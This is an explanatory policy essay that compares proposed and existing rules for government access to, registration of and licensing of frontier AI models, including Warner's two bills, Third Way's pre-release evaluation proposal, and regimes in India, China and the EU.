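On March 1, 2024, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology issued a short-lived advisory telling online platforms to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-testing" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. The advisory had no size threshold, application procedure or deadline for a decision. Because every chatbot at the time made mistakes, the advisory could have covered all of them.

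Startups objected, and within days a minister said the advisory was aimed at large platforms. On March 15 the ministry replaced it with a version that dropped the permission requirement and asked platforms to label unreliable models. The episode shows how quickly a government may retreat if it demands permission before deciding who needs it and how to get it. It is poor evidence against licensing in general, because officials never set up a system that anyone could apply to.

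### Early access under Warner's two bills

An early-access rule lets officials test a model themselves instead of relying on the developer's description. U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed one in July 2026. His *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, or Secure AI Act, would require developers to give the National Security Agency access to a frontier model, including its weights and the software needed to run it, at least 21 days before release. Developers would also have to enter the model in a public registry.

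Under the bill, the NSA would share guidance that developers could choose to follow. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) calls the arrangement "a mandatory checkpoint without a formal licensing regime". The bill does not make the developer wait if the NSA needs more than 21 days, and it has no procedure for settling disputes over the results.

The NSA's tests could be useful even without the power to block a model's release. The bill would let operators of power grids and other critical infrastructure try the model against their own systems before the public gets it, so they could fix the flaws it finds. Early access would help less with biological weapons, since nobody can prepare a country for a new pathogen in three weeks. Giving the NSA the weights also creates another copy that spies could try to steal. The registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues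 avoids this risk.

The bill defines a frontier model by what it can do, or could do after modification, rather than by compute. A new board would design the tests to decide which models count, but the bill sets no deadline for finishing them. The access duty has no delayed start date, so developers might at first have to judge for themselves whether they were covered.

A developer that failed to give access on time would owe at least $100,000 for each day its model was available without the NSA's guidance. Read literally, the penalty would continue until the guidance arrived, even after the developer had handed over the model, so for that developer the voluntary guidance would work rather like permission.

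The Attorney General would first have to give the developer seven days to withdraw the model and provide access. A company could therefore release a model without warning, gain a few days of publicity and withdraw it without paying anything.

Warner's second bill was stricter. The bill, called the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026), would have created an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), developers would have had to give the board access at least 45 days before release and put safety plans in place. The board would also have set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have had 30 days to report incidents, or 72 hours if there was an imminent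 threat to national security.

On September 29, Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Ted Cruz objected. He said the bill gave the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to address the growing number of different state laws. Cruz was working on his own bill on catastrophic risks with John Thune, the Republican leader, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Belmore reported that Warner would keep pushing his bill.

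The board's standards made the second bill more than an access rule, though it is unclear from the published accounts whether the board could have stopped a release. The 45 days could also have been a burden, since OpenAI waited only 12 days before fully launching GPT-5.6. A lighter rule can therefore delay a release longer than an informal approval, unless the developer gives access while still finishing the model.

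### When early access becomes a license

In August 2026, the think tank Third Way proposed going beyond early government access. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026) would require an independent evaluation of whether each new frontier model is safe to release. CAISI or a licensed private verifier would make the decision, and a model that failed could not be released to the public.

Early access becomes a license when the developer needs the evaluators' approval to release a model, rather than only having to give them time to test it. Suppose a developer hands over a finished model on March 1 and wants to release it on March 22. By then the evaluators might have found no serious danger, might have found that the model can shut down hospital computers, or might still be testing. Under the Secure AI Act, the developer could release the model on March 22 in all three cases. Under Sexton's proposal,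 it could do so only if the evaluators had cleared the model.

Sexton writes that the goal is not to give the government "a standing veto", which he thinks the White House already has. But an evaluator that must approve every model, and can refuse, also has a veto, though a law could make its use more predictable. He wants decisions to be transparent, limited in time and reversible where possible, with early access for those who defend critical infrastructure. He warns that CAISI's $15 million budget is too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

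An access rule can also work like a license when officials have other powers. If the NSA found a serious danger on day 10, it could tell the Commerce Department, which might impose export controls as it did on Anthropic's models in June. Knowing this, the developer might wait for a good result even though the Secure AI Act let it proceed. Congress could avoid accidentally creating a de facto license by stating which powers officials may use after a bad test, and on what evidence.

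The table compares what officials would learn under each rule with what they could do about it.

| Rule | What officials receive | When | Whether they can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry proposed by Hadfield and colleagues | A confidential description of the model | Before deployment | Only if the filing is missing, inadequate or deceptive |
| Biden's order | Training plans, security measures and test results | From the planning of a run | No |
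| EU AI Act | A notice, and more information on request | Often before training ends | Yes, but the developer need not wait for approval |
| State laws | Published reports, incident reports and some company filings | Mostly at or after release | No approval needed |
| China's filing for large public models | A self-assessment and test materials | Before public launch | Yes, by withholding the filing |
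| India's first advisory | A request for permission | Before public access | Yes, on paper |
| Secure AI Act | A working copy of the model | 21 days before release | No, if the developer gives access |
| AI Safety Board bill | Access to the model | 45 days before release | Not stated in published accounts |
| Third Way's proposal | A full evaluation | Before release | Yes |

### A step toward licensing or a substitute for it

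The lighter rules cost much less to run than a license, and they would give a regulator contacts to call in an emergency. Regulators can also use them to correct mistakes about which models are dangerous. If incident reports showed that most serious problems came from models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would know that a license based on that threshold would miss most of those problems.

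The main gap in these lighter measures is the period before release. After the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026, Representatives George Whitesides, a California Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a North Carolina Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. No federal agency had seen the incident coming, according to Whitesides' office in *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*. The bill would let evaluators ask developers how much of their AI research their own models were doing, including work that no person had reviewed. This would give the government useful warning of fast progress. But the power applies to testing agreements with the government, so a company that refused to sign one might avoid the questions. The bill also would not let officials stop the research.

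Filing rules also depend on someone checking compliance. Britain requires central government departments to publish records of certain algorithms they use, but has no formal penalty for departments that don't. Pi and colleagues counted fewer than ten records in 2022 and roughly 80 by 2025, after publication became mandatory. The increase suggests that a mandate helps even without penalties, but outsiders can't tell how many records are still missing.

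History partly supports the expectation that a registry will grow into a license. China moved from general guidance in 2021 to compulsory filing and then to close review of large models. Warner went from voluntary guidance to enforceable standards in about two months. In the United States, however, lighter rules have more often replaced heavier ones. California passed SB 53 after the governor vetoed SB 1047, and CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed while more modest ones became law. A developer that already publishes reports and undergoes audits can also argue that it doesn't need a license.

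Congress could regulate some models more strictly than others. EU chemicals law requires companies to register substances they make or import in quantities above one tonne a year, and to get authorization for those of high concern. An AI law could similarly require developers to register all frontier models but get licenses only for those that tests link to a few severe dangers. That would spare most developers a long review, though officials would still depend on imperfect tests to decide which models need a license.
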